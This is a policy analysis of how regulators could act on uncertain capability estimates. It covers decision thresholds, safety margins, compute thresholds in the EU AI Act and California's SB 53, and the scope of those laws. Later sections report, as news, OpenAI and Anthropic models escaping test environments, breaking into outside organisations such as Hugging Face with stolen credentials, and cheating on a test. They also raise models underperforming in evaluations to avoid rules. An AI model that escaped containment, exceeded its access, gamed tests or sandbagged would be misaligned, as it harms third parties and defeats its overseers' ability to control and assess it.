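Suppose DeepSeek had published neither number, and an outsider had only the upper figure of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP derived from the company's reported stock of chips. This report assumes that a single model took between 2% and 100% of that. The geometric mean of that range is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with an error of a factor of 7 either way, and the combined error grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 20. With everything else unchanged, the predictions become an index score of about 148 (128 to 167), 81% on GPQA (65% to 97%) and 45% on Cybench (7% to 90%). The two benchmark predictions are closer to CAISI's results than the original ones, but only by luck. The outsider would have overestimated the compute threefold, which happened to offset the low forecast for Cybench. The ranges are a better guide to how much the outsider knew, and the one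 for Cybench covers most of the possible scores.

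## Acting on an estimate: thresholds, margins and the cost of error

The worked estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1 put its score on a set of cybersecurity challenges between 5% and 66%. A regulator with a range that wide still has to choose whether to leave the model alone, test it or restrict it. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

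### When to act

If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, a regulator should act when:

p × (cost of missing a danger) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Acting is therefore worthwhile once p exceeds a break-even value:

break-even p = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In a hypothetical example, a model has an estimated 10% chance of being dangerous, based on its training compute and data. Releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm on average, and banning a safe one would forgo $5 billion of benefits. The break-even probability for a ban is 5/(5 + 10), or about 33%, so an estimate of 10% doesn't justify one.

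Now suppose the regulator can run a test for $10 million. The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and the regulator bans any model it flags. Skipping the test on a dangerous model allows an average of $9 billion in harm that the test would have prevented. Testing a safe model costs $260 million on average, including the $10 million test and the 5% chance of an unnecessary ban. The break-even probability for testing is then 0.26/(0.26 + 9), or 2.8%, so the same 10% estimate easily justifies a test.

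The test can also change whether the regulator bans a model. A flag would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 67%, which is enough for a ban, and a clean result would lower it to about 1%. The regulator should ban a model without testing it only if p is above about 82%, because even a clean result would then leave the probability above 33%. If nobody can test the model, the regulator has to compare the estimate from inputs directly with the 33% threshold.

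People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the decision. The developer loses much of the $5 billion if a regulator bans a safe model, while the public suffers most of the harm from a dangerous one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, warns that lawmakers who act too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A mistaken measure does less harm if officials can easily withdraw it. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary restrictions based on compute alone as long as regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary.

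Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company. Bonta alleges the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If testing a dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing the full $10 billion of harm, the break-even probability in the example would rise only from 2.8% to 3.0%. On these numbers, the danger of testing justifies securing the test environment but not skipping the test.

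### Safety margins

An uncertain estimate can make a model more worrying even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a known amount of effective compute, and the best estimate for an untested model is half that amount. If the estimate has a 90% range of a factor of 2 either way, there is a 5% chance that the model has reached the dangerous level. If the range is a factor of 10, as it was for DeepSeek-V3.1, the chance is 31%. (Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

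A safety margin allows for this uncertainty. To bring the chance down to the 2.8% at which testing stops being worthwhile, the best estimate would have to be below the dangerous level by a factor of 2.2 with a developer's narrower range and about 15 with an outsider's wider one.

Anthropic built margins into its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, in September 2023. It would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The company aimed to set its warning signs to appear at least a factor of 6 in effective compute before the danger did. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning level just after one test and have almost four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still leave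 it a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level.

The gap of 1.5 gave Anthropic time to finish the tests and respond while training continued. But the calculation only works if the warning signs appear that early, and nobody can confirm this until a model has the dangerous ability.

In October 2024, Anthropic made the fourfold increase one of two triggers for a full assessment, along with six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. By the rough conversion used for DeepSeek-V3.1, a fourfold increase corresponds to about 9 index points, nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer can compare two of its own models closely enough to notice such a change, but an outsider whose estimate could be off by a factor of 10 can't tell whether a model has met the trigger.

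Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026, and its policy now calls for a risk report every three to six months. A fixed schedule avoids the need to calculate effective compute, but how much a model can change between reports depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, six months adds a factor of 3.5, slightly less than the old fourfold trigger. At 112-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier from METR's findings about Anthropic, six months adds a factor of almost 11, which is more than the original sixfold margin. At that rate, the fourfold trigger would require a new test about every three and a half months.

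### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Governments have mostly used raw training compute, which is easier to calculate than effective compute. The main thresholds, in law or proposed, are:

| Training compute | Source | What crossing it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | Proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Monitoring of the training run |
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed by MIRI | A ban on the training run |
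| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to test it and reduce its risks |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

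A developer can rebut the presumption. Under Article 52 of the Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for systemic-risk models apply.

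The Act defines the abilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, so the developer's best argument will usually be that its model is far behind them. A developer that repeated GPT-4's training today, with the original methods and about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would cross the threshold but could easily use benchmark scores to show that its model is far behind. The developer has to provide the evidence, which makes sense because it can run the model and knows how it was trained.

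The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. This matters for models like DeepSeek-V3.1, which is below the threshold even though its general ability was close to that of OpenAI's o1.

SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, and its duties are lighter. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that a state agency must review developments every year because more models will cross the threshold over time.

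These developers must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A California Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch". Under the decision rule, light duties justify a low threshold because applying them to a safe model places little burden on its developer.

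MIRI's proposal combines the lowest thresholds with the harshest consequence, a ban. It is part of a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. People who agree will consider missing a dangerous model so harmful that even a very small probability of it justifies a ban. Others can accept the same rule but reject the proposal because they think extinction is much less likely or that a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits.

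The draft agreement would affect many models that few people consider dangerous. It would require monitoring the training of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues built to study data filtering, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP each. DeepSeek-V3 and the largest version of the biological model Evo 2 both exceed the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

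### How many models cross each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed the two thresholds now in law. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% intervals), with more models added each year than the year before. MIRI's thresholds would cover more models, since every model above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^24.

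At the invented price of $10 million per test, testing every model above 10^25 FLOP once would cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, which is less than the harm from one dangerous model in the earlier example. A shortage of qualified testers might limit testing more than the cost does.

A threshold can also rise automatically as the largest training run grows. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of 10 of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models covered each year through 2028. This keeps the workload manageable, but a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would fall below the threshold once someone trained another with 10^28, even if the smaller model were still dangerous.

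The forecast for 10^26 FLOP may be too high if developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to think the forecast is too high.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. A regulator can calculate compute before training starts, and cloud companies can help verify it without learning the details of a model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so small developers mostly avoid the regulatory burden. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to examine, then base safeguards on tests and risk assessments rather than on compute alone.

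Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system. It argues that if regulators ignored compute and measured danger directly, they would have to test every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Large companies could afford this, but many startups could not. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be applied until a model is released.

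The AI researcher Sara Hooker considers compute a poor guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based partly on an essay Hooker wrote while leading the company's research lab, makes two objections. Compute is an unreliable measure of ability, because data quality, model design and later training also matter. Even a model's ability is an unreliable measure of its risk, which also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with those doctors use for low birth weight, which have a much clearer link to harm. It also warns that developers could try to stay just below a threshold without making their models safer.

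One of Cohere's examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but it took only about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. Compute still ranks the two models incorrectly, since the better one used less of it.

The example doesn't refute the use of compute as a filter, because both models are below 10^25 FLOP and neither was at the frontier. To refute it, Hooker would need a dangerous model below the threshold. This was a weak point in the argument in 2024, when *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could point out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most compute. The primer also said that no existing model was likely to meet current thresholds, although later estimates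 put GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra above the EU threshold.

The argument is much stronger in late 2026, because models below 10^26 FLOP have advanced the frontier and GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested testing everything above a threshold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then raising it if those models proved safe. But a regulator who followed that advice and raised the threshold above GPT-4.5 would probably have exempted GPT-5 from testing. Heim and Koessler were more cautious about which way to move a threshold, noting that better methods are a reason to lower it and evidence that the models above it pose little risk is a reason to raise it.

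If better methods triple efficiency every year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has to fall to 10^25 after about two years and one month to represent the same effective compute. At the rate of 28-fold a year calculated earlier for Anthropic, it has to fall that far in a little over eight months. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so at the faster rate its threshold would have needed to fall tenfold by September.

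Hooker is right that compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and Heim and Koessler largely agree. They differ with Hooker on whether a rough filter is worth having. Its value depends on how many dangerous models it misses and how much it would cost to examine those models some other way. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP is now a poor filter by that standard, but a threshold that falls as methods improve could still save regulators a lot of unnecessary testing.

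### OpenAI, Hugging Face and SB 53

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an early test of SB 53. After escaping their test environment, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

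The most likely reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. A developer has to report losing control of a model only if someone died or was injured as a result, and no such deaths or injuries have been reported at Hugging Face. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law limits that term to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls. The models used what they found to cheat on a test, so someone could argue that this category applied, but that would be harder to establish.

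California's proposals support this explanation. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says a November report by the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers report any loss of control, whether or not it hurts anyone. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. If the injury requirement excluded the incident, dropping that requirement would fix the problem without changing the compute threshold.

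The models in the break-in may also have been trained with too little compute for SB 53 to apply. The law's definition of an incident covers frontier models, which take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If none of the models had passed that threshold, the break-in would have fallen outside the law even if someone had been hurt, and even if OpenAI had trained a larger model at some other time. OpenAI has said only that the models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that it had not yet released.

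The case therefore supports Hooker less than it first seems to. If the injury requirement was decisive, California could have lowered the threshold to 10^22 FLOP and still received no report. That would be a failure of the reporting duties, not of the compute filter. If the models were also below 10^26 FLOP, they would be the kind of example Hooker needed in 2024, models that a compute filter had missed but that could break into another company's systems. Heim and Koessler's advice to update thresholds would then apply, but California hadn't updated its threshold in time.

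Neither side addresses another weakness in the law, which is that a large developer's duty to publish a safety assessment applies before it deploys a new model, whereas OpenAI was testing these models, not selling them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and that Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. Bonta's lawsuit relies on California's laws against public nuisances and unfair competition, so the state has other ways to pursue a developer after an incident, but a lawsuit is a slow way to learn that an incident has happened.

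### Lower thresholds, larger companies and measured ability

Anthropic has proposed setting the law's threshold at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. This would bring more of its own models under the law, which is one reason to take the proposal seriously. It would also match the EU's threshold, so developers could use one calculation for both. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the law would probably cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028. With duties as light as SB 53's, that increase seems acceptable.

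But 10^25 FLOP is still a fixed threshold. It would not have covered DeepSeek-V3.1, and a few recent Claude models could be near or below it. Small distilled models could also be exempt.

Rules based on the size of the developer avoid this problem. California already uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties, and its November report would require every large frontier company to meet minimum safety standards. If such a rule covered all of a company's models, it would include unreleased models that were cheap to train. Revenue is also much easier to check than compute. But a well-funded laboratory with few customers might have little revenue, and knowing a company's size barely helps to identify which of its models are dangerous. A threshold based on total spending on compute would cover more of these laboratories, although the company would have to disclose that spending.

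California's report also suggests regulating how a company uses its chips. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. These rules would address the danger that AI will speed up its own development too quickly to control, a danger that limits on a single model's training compute cannot address. Wiblin points out that companies could relabel AI research as something else unless the law defines it carefully.

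Measured ability is closer than training compute to what regulators care about. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models as capable as those above its compute threshold. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Washington would create a regulator to oversee evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The weakness of all such rules is that someone has to test a model before knowing whether they apply, and a model that holds back in the test could escape them.

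Regulators would probably do best to use different evidence for different decisions. They can use a company's size to decide whether it has to report, and a compute threshold that falls over time, or a high score on a general index, to decide which models need thorough tests. Only those tests, or an incident, would normally justify a ban. If nobody can test a model, regulators would need strong evidence from its training inputs to ban it, such as a close match with a reference model already known to be dangerous.

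Emergencies need a different standard because there may be no time for a test. Under the proposal in California's report, the state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime.

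In the invented example, if banning a safe model for a year costs $5 billion, shutting it down for a week costs about $100 million. If the shutdown would prevent the full $10 billion of harm, the break-even probability is only about 1%. But a state that acted at 1% would be wrong in up to 99 cases out of 100, and courts and the public would soon stop trusting its orders. Requiring compelling evidence would avoid this, but the state would then let some real dangers continue while it gathered proof.
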